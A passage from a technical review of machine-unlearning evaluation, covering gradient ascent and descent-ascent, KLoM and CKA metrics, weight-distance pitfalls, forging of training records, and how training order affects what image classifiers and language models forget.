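| 4 | positive | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The original model classifies 13 of the 14 examples correctly and misclassifies the single negative at 3. The request is to forget two of the four positives at 4. A retrained model would keep the same boundary and get 11 of the remaining 12 right. Under descent-ascent, the two forgotten examples at 4 exactly cancel the two retained ones, so classifying that position correctly does not improve the algorithm's objective. The algorithm therefore moves the boundary to get the negative at 3 right, which misclassifies both retained positives at 4 and leaves 10 of the 12 right. This solution is also a local minimum of the ordinary loss, so small fine-tuning steps on the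 retain set cannot move the model away from it.

The averaging method can't explain this failure, because each forgotten example here counts as much as a retained one. Smaller ascent steps would fix this case, but Mavrothalassitis and colleagues point out that one can construct a similar example for any fixed ratio of step sizes. If the ascent steps are twice as large, for instance, the same cancellation occurs with three positives at 4 and a request to forget one of them.

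### Leaving the original model without reaching the retrained one

Some theorists ask only whether an algorithm leaves the original solution. Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, start descent-ascent near the original minimum and calculate whether small displacements from it grow or shrink. This depends on what they call coherence, which is high when the losses on different examples curve in similar directions. When the forgotten and retained examples are highly coherent, ascent on the forgotten examples largely cancels descent on the retained ones, and the model stays near the minimum, which it can escape when coherence is lower.

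Chang and Khanna treat escape as successful unlearning and failure to escape as unsuccessful unlearning. This can be misleading when the standard is retraining. In the one-coordinate case with eleven forgotten examples, the weight escapes and never settles, although retraining would have changed it by only about 0.01. Their theory is more useful for predicting whether an algorithm will have any effect than whether that effect will resemble retraining.

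Dolgova and colleagues compare the endpoints of unlearning with retraining in a constructed case where the original network relies on an easy cue and a retrained one would learn a harder cue instead. They measure direction by the strength of the features inside the network rather than by its weights. Training on random labels for the forget set produces a network where the easy feature is $(1-\varepsilon)/(2\varepsilon)$ times as strong as a feature that retraining would have added, where $\varepsilon$ is the forget set's share of the data. When the forget set is 5% of the data, this ratio is 9.5, whereas under retraining it goes to zero. Adding fine-tuning on the retain set to the random labels doesn't change the ratio.

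Gradient ascent does better in this case. It eventually reaches the same balance between the two features as retraining, but it can take nearly as long as full retraining, which removes the reason for using it. Ascent leads towards the retrained model in this construction because the forgotten data were suppressing the feature that the network needed to learn. With the linear classifier, adding an ascent term led away from the retrained model.

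### Measuring the distance in image classifiers

For a deep network, no formula gives the retrained weights, so Mavrothalassitis and colleagues measured distance from retraining by the models' outputs. They used KLoM, short for "KL divergence of margins", a metric that Georgiev and colleagues introduced. A classifier's margin on an image is how far its score for the right class exceeds its scores for the others. An evaluator trains 100 models on all the data and unlearns the forget set from each, then trains another 100 from scratch on the retain set. Each group yields 100 margins for an image $x$, and the metric compares the two distributions:

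$$\text{KLoM}(x) = D_{KL}\big(\text{margins of retrained models on } x \,\big\|\, \text{margins of unlearned models on } x\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}(P\|Q)$ is the average of $\log(P/Q)$ over outcomes drawn from $P$, and it is zero if $P$ and $Q$ are identical. The evaluator calculates it for each image and usually reports the 95th percentile for the forget set, the retain set and a validation set of unseen images. An algorithm therefore scores poorly if the divergence is large for more than 5% of the images in a set, even if the average is small.

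Suppose the retrained models' margins on one image form a bell curve centred on 2, with a standard deviation of 1. If the unlearned models' margins form an equally wide curve centred on 5, KLoM is $3^2/2$, or 4.5. If the algorithm overshoots and their curve is centred on −1, KLoM is again 4.5. Unlike the efficacy score, KLoM has a target and penalises excessive forgetting. But it measures only the distance from that target, so an evaluator has to look at the margins to tell whether a model has forgotten too little or too much.

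The large number of models is necessary. When Mavrothalassitis and colleagues used only 20 or 50 per group, the original and retrained models seemed to differ considerably even on the retain and validation sets, where they should be similar. The distributions stabilized only above about 80.

Their main experiments used a small image classifier, ResNet-9, and nine forget sets of 10, 100 or 500 images from CIFAR-10. Three sets were random, and the other six contained images chosen for their strong and related influence on the classifier's predictions. For each set, they tried 35 combinations of settings for gradient ascent and 48 for descent-ascent. Across the sets, most runs either did very little or broke the model, but the difficulty varied. On one set of highly influential images, no run showed any sign of unlearning. On a random set, some gradient-ascent runs came closer to the retrained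 model's behavior on the forgotten images but did considerable damage elsewhere. Georgiev and colleagues likewise found that earlier methods often produced models with worse overall KLoM scores than the original model.

The experiments only partly support the theory. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues attribute the failures to statistical dependence between the forget and retain sets, and consistent with this, the harder forget sets were the ones they chose for their structure. But KLoM doesn't show whether a failed run moved in the wrong direction or too far in the right one, so the image experiments cannot confirm the opposite-sides result.

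They also advise against testing on MNIST, the dataset behind Becker and Liebig's main argument. With 10% of the training images in the forget set, the 95th-percentile KLoM between the original and retrained models was 1.79 on the forgotten images and 1.71 on the validation images. The forgotten images had so many near-duplicates in the retain set that the original model already matched the retrained model about as closely on them as on the validation images, so an algorithm could appear successful by doing almost nothing. Becker and Liebig partly avoided this problem by training on only 100 images per class and removing up to a whole class.

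### The missing stopping point

An algorithm that starts by moving toward the retrained model must also stop at the right point. Georgiev and colleagues call this the problem of missing targets, because nobody knows what loss a retrained model would have on a forgotten example without retraining. That loss may be no higher than the original model's. Georgiev, Park and colleagues point out that some sentences in the Harry Potter books could just as well appear in other texts. Retraining can also raise the loss on retained examples that resemble forgotten ones, whereas descent-ascent is meant to keep that loss low.

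The right time to stop also varies between examples. Georgiev and colleagues ran SCRUB, a method related to descent-ascent, and tracked how plausible the unlearned models' outputs on individual images would be for retrained models. For many forgotten images, the outputs first moved closer to those of retrained models and then away again, at times that differed between images. When the outputs for some images had reached their targets, those for others had not yet reached theirs or had already passed them.

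To test whether the missing targets were the obstacle, Georgiev and colleagues fine-tuned the original model to match a retrained model's outputs on the forget set and a sample of the retain set. On all three groups of images, the results came close to those of retraining with less than 5% of the computation, and longer runs rarely made results on the forgotten images worse. They infer that a model with nearly the right behaviour exists close to the original in weight space. Ordinary gradient ascent misses it because its loss doesn't specify a target.

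The experiment needs a retrained model, so it isn't a practical method. Georgiev and colleagues' practical version predicts the retrained outputs from a statistical model of how each training image affects each prediction. It worked nearly as well, but estimating the statistical model required training at least 1,000 classifiers in advance. An estimate that needed much less computation also worked, but less well.

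### Random forget sets

If the forget set is a random sample of the training data, a simple calculation supplies part of the missing target. A retrained model has never seen the forgotten examples, and they come from the same distribution as the test data, so its accuracy on the two should be about the same. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues make this precise with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent results can stray from its expected value:

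$$P\big(|\text{test accuracy} - \text{forget-set accuracy}| \ge \epsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2|D_f|\epsilon^2}.$$

Here test accuracy means accuracy on the whole distribution that the data come from. For 500 random images, the chance that accuracy on those images differs from test accuracy by ten percentage points or more is below one in 10,000. For 100 images, the upper bound on that chance is 27%. For ten images, the bound exceeds 100%, so it is uninformative.

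Any method that pushes accuracy on a large random forget set far below test accuracy has therefore moved the model away from the retrained one. The repaired Amnesiac networks from the *PRUNE* experiments are a clear example, since they classified most new images correctly and almost all the forgotten ones incorrectly.

The lemma doesn't establish the stronger conclusion that Mavrothalassitis and colleagues draw, that unlearning a random set is impossible without degrading the model. An original model usually does better on its training data than on test data, so unlearning should lower accuracy on the forget set from the training level to the test level. The lemma even suggests a stopping rule based on test accuracy, which an owner can measure without retraining. But the rule applies only to average accuracy, so it can't supply a target for each example.

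It also fails when the deleted data are not a random sample. When Becker and Liebig removed a whole class of digits, the retrained networks classified none of the forgotten images correctly, although the original networks' test accuracy was 87%. People who ask a company to delete their data aren't a random sample either, and one person's photographs resemble each other.

### How training history changes the outcome

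Each problem so far has had one original model, but training on the same data in a different order can produce different original models. The same unlearning algorithm may then need to move the parameters a different distance from each one.

The toy model shows this. Suppose again that its weight starts at 0 and that it trains on one number at a time, moving the weight halfway to that number. The 2 always comes before the 4, but the 9 can come first, second or last. Retraining without the 9 gives 2.5 in every case. The table shows the results of using the same gradient ascent, with a step size of 0.05, to forget the 9.

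| Position of the 9 | Original | After 2 steps | After 4 steps | After 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.63 | 2.50 | 1.13 | −1.47 |
| Second | 4.50 | 3.56 | 2.41 | 0.23 |
| Last | 5.75 | 5.07 | 4.24 | 2.67 |

The right number of steps is two for the first model, four for the second and seven for the third. On the fourth step, the first model is moving away from the retrained weight while the third is still moving towards it. An evaluator who knew only the algorithm and the data could not tell whether a model was moving towards the retrained weight or away from it.

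Yu and colleagues call an unlearned model *retrain equivalent* if the average squared distance between its predictions and a retrained model's is at most some tolerance $\varepsilon$. In linear regression with more weights than examples, two models that learned the same two datasets in opposite orders almost certainly differ in the directions that the forgotten inputs span, where gradient ascent makes differences grow exponentially. After enough steps, the distance $d_t$ between the two models' predictions on $m$ test inputs therefore satisfies

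$$d_t \ge C\,(1+\rho_\star)^{2t}, \qquad C = \frac{\sigma_U^2\,\|P_U\Delta w_0\|^2}{4m},$$

where $P_U\Delta w_0$ is the initial difference in those directions, $\sigma_U$ measures how strongly the test inputs respond to them, and $\rho_\star$ is a positive growth rate.

Two models that are both within $\varepsilon$ of the same retrained model can be at most $4\varepsilon$ apart. Once $d_t$ exceeds $4\varepsilon$, at least one of the two models has failed to stay within $\varepsilon$ of the retrained model. With the toy model's growth of 10% per step, an initial difference of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.01, this happens after eight steps.

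The retrained model also depends on the order of training, so each original model arguably needs its own target. This objection weakens the result for short runs. The result still holds for long runs, because the distance between two fixed targets stays the same while the distance between the unlearned models keeps growing. But long runs of gradient ascent ruin a model anyway, so the practical question is whether training history matters within a few steps.

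Yu and colleagues ran the refusal experiment, described earlier for a one-billion-parameter Llama model, on five language models with up to 14 billion parameters. They trained four copies of each model on the four datasets, with the refusal dataset first, second, third or last. Besides gradient ascent, they tried two gentler variants, NPO and SimNPO, which also use only the forget set.

The copies diverged within a few steps, including some that had begun with nearly identical predictions. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the refusals by 14.9 if the model had learned them first and by 2.9 if it had learned them last. In the two largest models, the change in accuracy on mathematics problems differed by more than 20 percentage points between training orders. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, the copy that had learned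 the refusals last forgot them least. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, gradient ascent even made the refusals slightly more likely in that copy.

Gradient ascent does worst when the refusals came last in training. In that case, a checkpoint from just before the refusal stage is the retrained model, so an owner who had saved it could unlearn exactly by loading it. The cause of this recency effect is unclear. Yu and colleagues suggest that falling step sizes at the end of training may leave the model especially well fitted to the last dataset, but they tested only schedules in which the step size falls.

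Training order also affected what the models forgot. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a Llama model three responses to each of 40 unsafe requests: a refusal and two differently worded harmful answers. They trained it in all six possible orders, then made it unlearn one of the harmful wordings. The other wording became much less likely only in the two orders where the unlearned wording had come first. In the other four orders, the model lost the unlearned wording but kept the harmful behaviour.

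These experiments compare unlearned models only with one another, so they don't show which copies moved towards a retrained model. The argument also doesn't cover methods that use the retain set, so it is narrower than the paper's title suggests. According to Yu and colleagues, an algorithm can have at most two of three properties: retrain equivalence, independence from training history, and reliance on the forget set alone.

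The length of training matters as well as its order. Some networks first memorise their training data and learn to generalise only much later, which is known as grokking. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) reports that before grokking, the gradients of the forget and retain sets had a correlation of at least 0.99, so almost any step that affected one set affected the other. After grokking, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.52, and unlearning worked better. Chang and Khanna agree that weaker alignment makes forgetting easier, but they derive the weaker alignment from more memorisation rather than less. The two results come from different models, and together they give little reason to expect a general rule about which kind of training makes unlearning easier.

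On their project page, Yu and colleagues conclude that comparing unlearning algorithms without regard to training history is unfair, since different algorithms respond to it differently. A fair test would run every algorithm on the same set of original models, including models with different training orders. This dependence on training history also complicates Becker and Liebig's proposal to choose metrics by the direction in which an algorithm moves the parameters. Gradient ascent doesn't always move parameters in the same direction relative to the retrained model, so an evaluator would have to measure the direction for each model.

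## Measuring direction in weights and in internal representations

An evaluator who can afford to retrain a model for reference can measure direction by comparing weights. *SUPREME* includes the Euclidean distance between the unlearned weights $w_u$ and the retrained weights $w_r$, taken over every weight in the network:

$$d(w_u, w_r) = \sqrt{\sum_i (w_{u,i} - w_{r,i})^2}.$$

Distance alone doesn't give a direction. For that, the evaluator can take the change that the algorithm made to the original weights $w$, and the change that retraining would have made, and compute the cosine of the angle between them:

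$$\cos = \frac{(w_u-w)\cdot(w_r-w)}{\|w_u-w\|\,\|w_r-w\|}.$$

A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle and −1 means opposite directions. In the toy model, the original weight is 5 and the retrained weight is 3. An algorithm that stops at 4 and one that overshoots to −3 both have a cosine of 1, so the cosine is hard to interpret without the distance.

### Why a comparison of weights can mislead

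Suppose a network with two hidden units computes $a_1\max(0, b_1x) + a_2\max(0, b_2x)$ and has weights $(b_1, b_2, a_1, a_2)$. The original model has weights (1, −1, 3, 2). Retraining without the forget set gives (1, −1, 3, 1), so a perfect unlearning algorithm would change only the last weight, from 2 to 1.

Another retraining run with a different seed might learn the same two hidden units in the opposite order. Its weights would then be (−1, 1, 1, 3), but it would give the same output as the first retrained model for every input.

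| Model | Weights | Distance to first retrained model | Distance to second retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, −1, 3, 2) | 1 | 3.6 |
| Perfectly unlearned | (1, −1, 3, 1) | 0 | 4 |

Measured against the second run, the original model looks better than the perfectly unlearned one. The cosine between the change that yields the perfectly unlearned model and the change that would yield the second run's weights is −0.28, so a perfect algorithm would seem to have moved the weights slightly in the wrong direction. The number of possible orders of the hidden units rises from two with two units to more than 3.6 million with ten.

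Because of such problems, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization*, recommend comparing outputs instead of weights.

*SUPREME* shows how uninformative weight distance can be. It used six methods to remove one person at a time from a face classifier, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The original and retrained networks shared a random seed, yet each method's unlearned networks were on average between 31.5 and 32.3 units from the retrained ones. Despite these similar distances, the unlearned networks' accuracy on the forgotten person ranged from an exact match with retraining to 89 percentage points above it.

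Geometry probably explains the narrow range. If the original model is 31.5 units from the retrained one, moving it about 7 units at a right angle to the line between them increases the distance only to 32.3. In a space with millions of dimensions, most directions are nearly at right angles to any given line, so an algorithm can change a network's behaviour a great deal without changing the distance much.

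### Different data can produce the same weights

Even a distance of zero would not prove that a model's owner had deleted anything. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that weights don't identify the data used to train them, because different batches can produce the same training step.

A one-weight model with squared loss shows this. The gradient on a batch depends only on the average of its numbers, so a batch of 9 and 1 moves the weight exactly as far as a batch of 4 and 6. If someone asks the owner to delete the 9, the owner can replace "9 and 1" with "4 and 6" throughout the training record and leave every recorded weight unchanged. The new record describes a possible training run that never used the 9.

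Thudi and colleagues call this forging. A training record lists the weights $w_t$ and the batch $x_t$ at each step, and an auditor accepts it if repeating every step gives nearly the recorded result:

$$d\big(w_{t+1},\, g(w_t, x_t)\big) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $g$ is the update rule and ε allows for rounding differences between computers. A forging map replaces the batches, keeps the weights, and still passes this check. When such a map exists, the original model is also a model that training without the deleted data could have produced. If unlearning means reaching weights that are possible without the forget set, the owner has finished before starting.

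Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning can be defined only by the algorithm used, and that a model's owner must give auditors evidence of having run it. A record of retraining isn't enough, since the owner can forge one.

Thudi and colleagues' argument is strongest against an owner who offers weights as proof of deletion. It has less force against the (ε, δ) definition, which depends on how probable a model is after retraining rather than whether it is possible. Honest retraining samples batches at random, so it would rarely use the ones that imitate the deleted data. Thudi and colleagues reply that an owner could adjust the sampling until the two distributions match, but this changes the training algorithm that defines the retrained model. A researcher who runs both procedures can still compare the results. One later proposal, *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*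 (2025), tries to help auditors by replacing the comparison of weights with a statistical independence test on outputs.

### Where weight distance still helps

Weight distance is meaningful when the loss has a single minimum, as in many linear models, because there are no hidden units to swap and every seed leads to the same place. If the retain loss $L_r$ also curves upward by at least $\mu$ in every direction, an evaluator can limit the distance without retraining:

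$$\|w - w_r\| \le \frac{\|\nabla L_r(w)\|}{\mu}.$$

In the toy model, the gradient at 5 is 8 and the curvature is 4, so the limit is 8/4 = 2, which is the actual distance. Mahdavi and colleagues rely on the same kind of assumption to bound the distance between unlearned and retrained weights, and concede that it doesn't hold globally for neural networks.

A shared starting point can also make distances more informative. *SUPREME* includes a vision transformer, a larger type of image network. Its original and retrained versions both started from the same pre-trained weights. When the task was to forget 0.1% of the images at random, distances from the retrained model ranged from 33 to 232. The two methods with distances above 170 had lost 54 and 91 points of test accuracy, so a very large distance was a sign of damage. However, a method could fail even at a small distance. Training on random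 labels left the network only 36 units away, but it classified 13% of the forgotten images correctly, compared with 90% for the retrained network.

### Comparing what happens inside the network

Instead of comparing weights, an evaluator can feed the same images to two networks and compare their internal activations. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, did this at the penultimate layer, whose activations are the input to the layer that makes the final prediction. Write $h_o(x)$, $h_u(x)$ and $h_r(x)$ for the lists of activations that the original, unlearned and retrained models produce for image $x$. The mean representation shift due to unlearning, over a set of images $S$, is

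$$\Delta_u^S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S} h_u(x) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S} h_o(x),$$

and $\Delta_r^S$ is the same with the retrained model in place of the unlearned one. The cosine between the two shifts measures whether unlearning moved the average activations in the direction that retraining would have. Yong and colleagues calculate it separately for the forget set and the retain set.

Reordering the hidden units would distort this cosine, just as it distorts weight distance. In the main experiment, all the networks started from the same weights, pretrained on CIFAR-100, so the units probably kept roughly the same roles.

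The second measure, CKA, avoids the problem. Let $X$ and $Y$ contain the activations of two models on the same images, one row per image, after subtraction of each model's average. Then $XX^{\top}$ is a table of dot products that describes how similar the first model's activations are for each pair of images, and

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^{\top},\,YY^{\top}\rangle}{\|XX^{\top}\|\,\|YY^{\top}\|}$$

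compares the two tables. The result is 1 if they are identical up to scale. If each network had a single activation, CKA would be the square of the ordinary correlation between them. Reordering the hidden units leaves every dot product the same, so it doesn't affect CKA.

The two measures are complementary because the cosine depends only on where the average image goes, while CKA subtracts the averages and depends on how the images are arranged around them.

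### Direction and closeness in seven methods

Yong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and used seven methods to remove one class of 5,000 images. As references, they trained ten models from scratch without that class. An eleventh retrained model served as a control. The table gives average cosines and CKA values against the ten references. "Membership" is the result of a membership inference attack on the forgotten images.

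| Model | Forget / retain accuracy | Membership | CKA: forget / retain | Cosine: forget / retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% / 98.4% | 81.1% | 0.580 / 0.916 | – |
| Held-out retrained | 0% / 98.7% | 26.3% | 0.800 / 0.926 | 0.956 / 0.543 |
| SCRUB | 0% / 99.0% | 40.2% | 0.517 / 0.819 | 0.925 / −0.280 |
| Amnesiac | 0% / 97.9% | 4.2% | 0.087 / 0.786 | 0.767 / 0.278 |
| SSD | 0% / 97.4% | 4.9% | 0.603 / 0.897 | 0.884 / −0.336 |
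| POUR-P | 0% / 98.4% | 10.8% | 0.627 / 0.915 | 0.816 / 0.401 |
| POUR-D | 0.02% / 96.9% | 11.0% | 0.630 / 0.891 | 0.849 / 0.064 |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6% / 84.3% | 22.1% | 0.443 / 0.750 | 0.884 / −0.281 |
| UNSIR | 0% / 27.6% | 20.1% | 0.017 / 0.044 | 0.703 / 0.144 |

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter most for the forget set. The two POUR methods act directly on the internal representations. Boundary Shrink shifts the classifier's decision boundary, and UNSIR damages the network and then repairs it.

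"Amnesiac" here is very probably the relabelling method, not the subtraction method that Becker and Liebig tested. Yong and colleagues don't specify which one they used, but they list an optimiser, a learning rate and five epochs of training as its settings, and subtracting stored updates needs none of these. Subtraction would also have undone practically all the training on CIFAR-10, because a batch of 128 images has less than a one in 700,000 chance of containing no images from a class that makes up a tenth of the data. Repair training after subtraction could also explain the settings, but that seems less likely. So we can't infer from this study which way Becker and Liebig's networks moved.

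Five of the seven methods look almost perfect by accuracy alone, but their internal activations differ much more. SCRUB moved the average activation for the forgotten images in nearly the same direction as retraining did, with a cosine of 0.925, the highest of any method. Yet its CKA with a retrained model on those images fell from 0.580 before unlearning to 0.517, which means the arrangement of the images relative to one another became less like a retrained model's.

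A high cosine on the forget set is also easy to get, even for an algorithm that badly damages the network. UNSIR scored 0.703, although its network classified only 28% of the retained images correctly. The original model's activations for a class it recognises well are distinctive, so anything that destroys their pattern is likely to shift the average activation in partly the same direction as retraining does.

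The attack results show overshooting that isn't visible in the accuracies. Yong and colleagues count a lower membership result as better, but the retrained model scored 26.3%, while Amnesiac and SSD scored below 5%. These two methods therefore made the forgotten images look less like training data than images a network had never trained on.

Yong and colleagues checked whether the differences could be ordinary variation between seeds by computing each measure for pairs drawn from the ten retrained models. They repeated this 10,000 times with resampled sets of models, obtaining a reference range each time. If a method fell outside the range at least 95% of the time, they called it detectably inconsistent with retraining. If it fell outside 5% of the time or less, they had detected no inconsistency, and they treated anything in between as inconclusive.

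They applied this test to the four measures in the table and to two versions of forget-set CKA, one computed along the direction of the retraining shift and the other at right angles to it. Every method failed on all six measures, except that POUR-P was inconclusive on both retain-set measures. The held-out retrained model passed on five and was inconclusive on forget-set cosine. SCRUB narrowly failed on that cosine, with 0.925 against a range of 0.934 to 0.960, but its CKA of 0.517 was far below the range of 0.777 to 0.836.

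Yong and colleagues also argue that the remaining mismatch is concentrated along the direction of retraining. Their controls support this well for the two POUR methods. For SCRUB and SSD, the mismatch along that direction was not clearly unusual compared with the mismatch along random directions, and for Amnesiac and UNSIR the mismatch was severe everywhere.

### Direction on the retained data

On the retain set, SCRUB, SSD and Boundary Shrink had negative cosines, meaning they moved the average activations partly against the direction of retraining. An algorithm can thus move towards the retrained model on some inputs and away from it on others, and describing it with a single label such as "towards the retrained model" would hide this difference.

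The retain-side cosine needs care, though, because even the held-out retrained model scored only 0.543. Random variation between training runs could produce a value like that by itself. Suppose the average activations of the original model and two retrained models differ from a common point by independent random deviations $e_o$, $e_1$ and $e_2$, each with expected squared length $\sigma^2$. Both retraining shifts start from the original model, so they share its deviation, and their cosine is about

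$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(e_1-e_o)\cdot(e_2-e_o)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\,\|e_1-e_o\|^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

The "direction of retraining" on retained data may therefore be largely the reverse of the original model's random deviation. The CKA results fit this reading, since the original model's value on the retain set (0.916) was already within the retrained models' range (0.914 to 0.936). An algorithm therefore had little to correct there, and it would have been better to leave the retained activations unchanged.

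How far an algorithm moved them is then more important than the angle. Yong and colleagues report the length of each method's shift relative to retraining's, in an appendix whose cosines differ slightly from the averages above. If $R$ is the relative length, elementary geometry gives the distance that remains between the unlearned and retrained averages, as a multiple of the distance before unlearning:

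$$\sqrt{1 + R^2 - 2R\cos}.$$

A result below 1 means that the average ended closer to the retrained model than it began.

| Method | Forget set: relative length | Forget set: remaining distance | Retain set: relative length | Retain set: remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | 1.07 | 0.35 | 4.58 | 5.0 |
| Boundary Shrink | 1.17 | 0.47 | 4.61 | 5.0 |
| POUR-D | 1.10 | 0.51 | 1.19 | 1.5 |
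| POUR-P | 1.09 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.9 |
| SSD | 1.31 | 0.58 | 2.61 | 3.1 |
| Amnesiac | 1.61 | 1.02 | 1.78 | 1.6 |
| UNSIR | 1.74 | 1.23 | 7.28 | 7.1 |

Only POUR-P ended closer to the retrained model on both the forget and retained sets. Amnesiac had a fairly high cosine on the forget set, about 0.8, but it moved so far that the average forgotten image ended no closer to the retrained model than it had started. SCRUB covered most of the distance to the retrained model on the forget set but left the retained images five times as far from it as before, even though its retained accuracy was slightly higher than the retrained model's.

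### Do internal differences matter?

Two networks can differ internally and still make identical predictions. If the last layer adds two activations, then (3, 1) and (2, 2) give the same output. Yong and colleagues prove the general case by taking each forgotten image's activations and adding a vector that the last layer maps to zero. A model whose outputs match a retrained model's may therefore still have different representations. That difference need not matter to someone who only receives the outputs, but it matters more to someone with the weights, who can replace the last layer.

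Yong and colleagues tried that attack by freezing each network and training a new last layer with the correct labels for all ten classes. On the forgotten class, the new layer was 98% accurate for the original model and 45% for a retrained one. For the unlearning algorithms, it was 46% accurate for SCRUB, 70% for SSD and POUR-D, 75% for Amnesiac and 83% for POUR-P. SCRUB was therefore closest to retraining and POUR-P furthest from it, although POUR-P had one of the two best CKA values on the forget set. This shows that measures of internal representations can differ from each other as much as they differ from accuracy.

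The relearning test measured how quickly a model could relearn the forgotten class. Yong and colleagues fine-tuned each model on five forgotten images and counted the epochs until it recognised at least 90% of the test images in that class.

| Model | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed | Retained test accuracy at recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
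| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

The SSD and POUR-D models give the best evidence of leftover information, since they recovered sooner than any retrained model and kept most of their other abilities. SCRUB's recovery in four or five epochs is much less convincing because its retained accuracy was 0%. A network that gives the same answer for every image could also score 100% on the forgotten class and 0% on the others. Recovery speed, like the efficacy score, can mislead if nobody checks whether the network still works.

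Amnesiac's result suggests that a larger mismatch with retraining doesn't always mean more leftover knowledge. Its CKA on the forget set was 0.087, far below that of the other methods in this test, yet it never recovered the forgotten knowledge within the time allowed. Training on wrong labels may have trained the network to avoid the right answer, and relearning from five images may not have been enough to undo that. SSD and POUR-D were much closer to retraining by CKA, but they relearned faster than retrained models did. With three runs per method, the test shows that some internal differences have practical consequences, but it doesn't establish that CKA predicts them.

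### Other networks and another way to plot direction

A method's direction also depends on the network. When Yong and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100 with a larger network, ResNet-50, SCRUB's cosine was negative on the forget set as well, and the network still classified 68% of the forgotten images correctly. On TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, Amnesiac's cosine was slightly higher on retained images than on forgotten ones, the reverse of the usual pattern.

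Each of these additional experiments used one retrained model. The CIFAR-100 networks also didn't start from pre-trained weights, so their hidden units may not have lined up well enough for the cosines to mean much. All the experiments removed whole classes. An average shift can describe a class, because its images resemble each other, but it would reveal little about scattered individual examples.

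In the main experiment, Yong and colleagues checked three earlier layers. The cosines there were close to zero, and the original model's CKA with a retrained one was already around 0.9. The direction they measured is therefore mostly specific to the penultimate layer.

CKA can indicate direction without a cosine if it is computed against two references. In *AI Engram*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) plotted each unlearned model's similarity to the original model against its similarity to a retrained model. An ideal method scores low on the first and high on the second. Their own method, which subtracts an estimate of the weights responsible for a class, came closest to the retrained model after a search for the best strength setting. Adding the initial, untrained model as a third reference would directly test Becker and Liebig's explanation by showing whether a method had moved towards it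 or had only damaged the trained model.

### Evidence that methods differ little

Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, found little sign in small networks that methods with very different update rules leave different traces. Such differences would be expected if an algorithm's family determined its direction. They trained classifiers with two hidden layers on ten tabular datasets, such as bank-marketing and medical records, and removed 1%, 5% or 10% of the records at random. Their four main methods were gradient ascent, a form of descent-ascent called NegGrad+, fine-tuning and SCRUB.

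For each record they computed the cosine similarity $s(x)$ between the activations of the unlearned and retrained models. Their main measure compares forgotten with retained records:

$$M_2 = \operatorname*{mean}_{x\in D_f} s(x) - \operatorname*{median}_{x\in D_r} s(x).$$

Zero means that forgotten records match the retrained model as well as retained ones do. A second measure, $M_3$, is the average similarity of forgotten records to the retrained model after unlearning, minus the same average before unlearning. A positive value means that unlearning moved the records' internal representations towards those of the retrained model, so $M_3$ measures direction.

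Averaged over the datasets, $M_3$ was negative for all four methods, meaning that they had moved the forgotten records slightly away from the retrained model. This held whether the methods raised the loss on the forget set, lowered it on the retain set, or did both. $M_2$ was also negative for all four. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Cosma and Finke could not distinguish any two methods by $M_2$, by membership inference, or by $M_4$, which can be computed without a retrained model. But fine-tuning and SCRUB preserved accuracy on the retain set better than the other two methods. Cosma and Finke conclude that the remaining differences come from the unlearning task rather than from any particular algorithm.

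That conclusion is stronger than their data support. Failing to detect a difference between methods doesn't show that they are equal. The effects were also tiny, with $M_2$ between −0.0008 and −0.0047 on a scale where nearly every similarity was close to 1. The result also depended on which average they used for retained records. Using the mean instead of the median cut the number of significant results from 12 out of 12 to 3 and reversed the sign of five. When Cosma and Finke trained in small batches, as most people do, $M_2$ became positive for three of the four methods. They attribute this to the order of the batches, which makes the original and retrained models diverge even from the same starting weights.

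A fifth method, Bad Teacher, bears more directly on Becker and Liebig's distinction because it trains the model to imitate an untrained network's outputs on the forget set, and so aims for something like the initial model. Its $M_2$ had the same sign as the other methods', but at the largest forget-set size it was −0.0048, more than twice the magnitude of any of theirs. Cosma and Finke emphasise the shared sign. The difference in magnitude is compatible with the idea that aiming for an untrained network leaves a model farther from a retrained one, though they don't report a test of this.

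Larger networks separated the methods more clearly. $M_4$ measures how close each forgotten record is to its nearest retained neighbour, as a percentile of the same closeness among retained records, so 0.5 is typical. In ResNet-18 image classifiers, the original models scored about 0.5. NegGrad+ lowered this to between 0.03 and 0.16 and SCRUB to between 0.11 and 0.37, so both had pushed the forgotten images unusually far from the retained ones. Cosma and Finke leave open whether better settings would prevent this. In a simpler image network with three convolutional layers, most methods stayed near 0.5, so the similarity between methods may be partly due to small networks and gentle updates.

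## Whether one metric can fairly compare all methods

The table compares four metrics for a ten-class image classifier after a request to forget some randomly chosen images. "Far side" means the algorithm has moved the model past the original, away from the retrained one. Retraining usually raises the loss on forgotten images, and the last row covers the rarer case in which retraining would lower the loss.

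| Where the model ends up | Accuracy on the forget set | Membership inference attack | Efficacy score | Distance from retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Near 100% | Often succeeds | High | As large as the change retraining would make, which may be small |
| Close to a retrained model | Near test accuracy | About chance | Lower | Near zero |
| Initial model | About 10% | About chance | Low, often below the retrained model's | Large |
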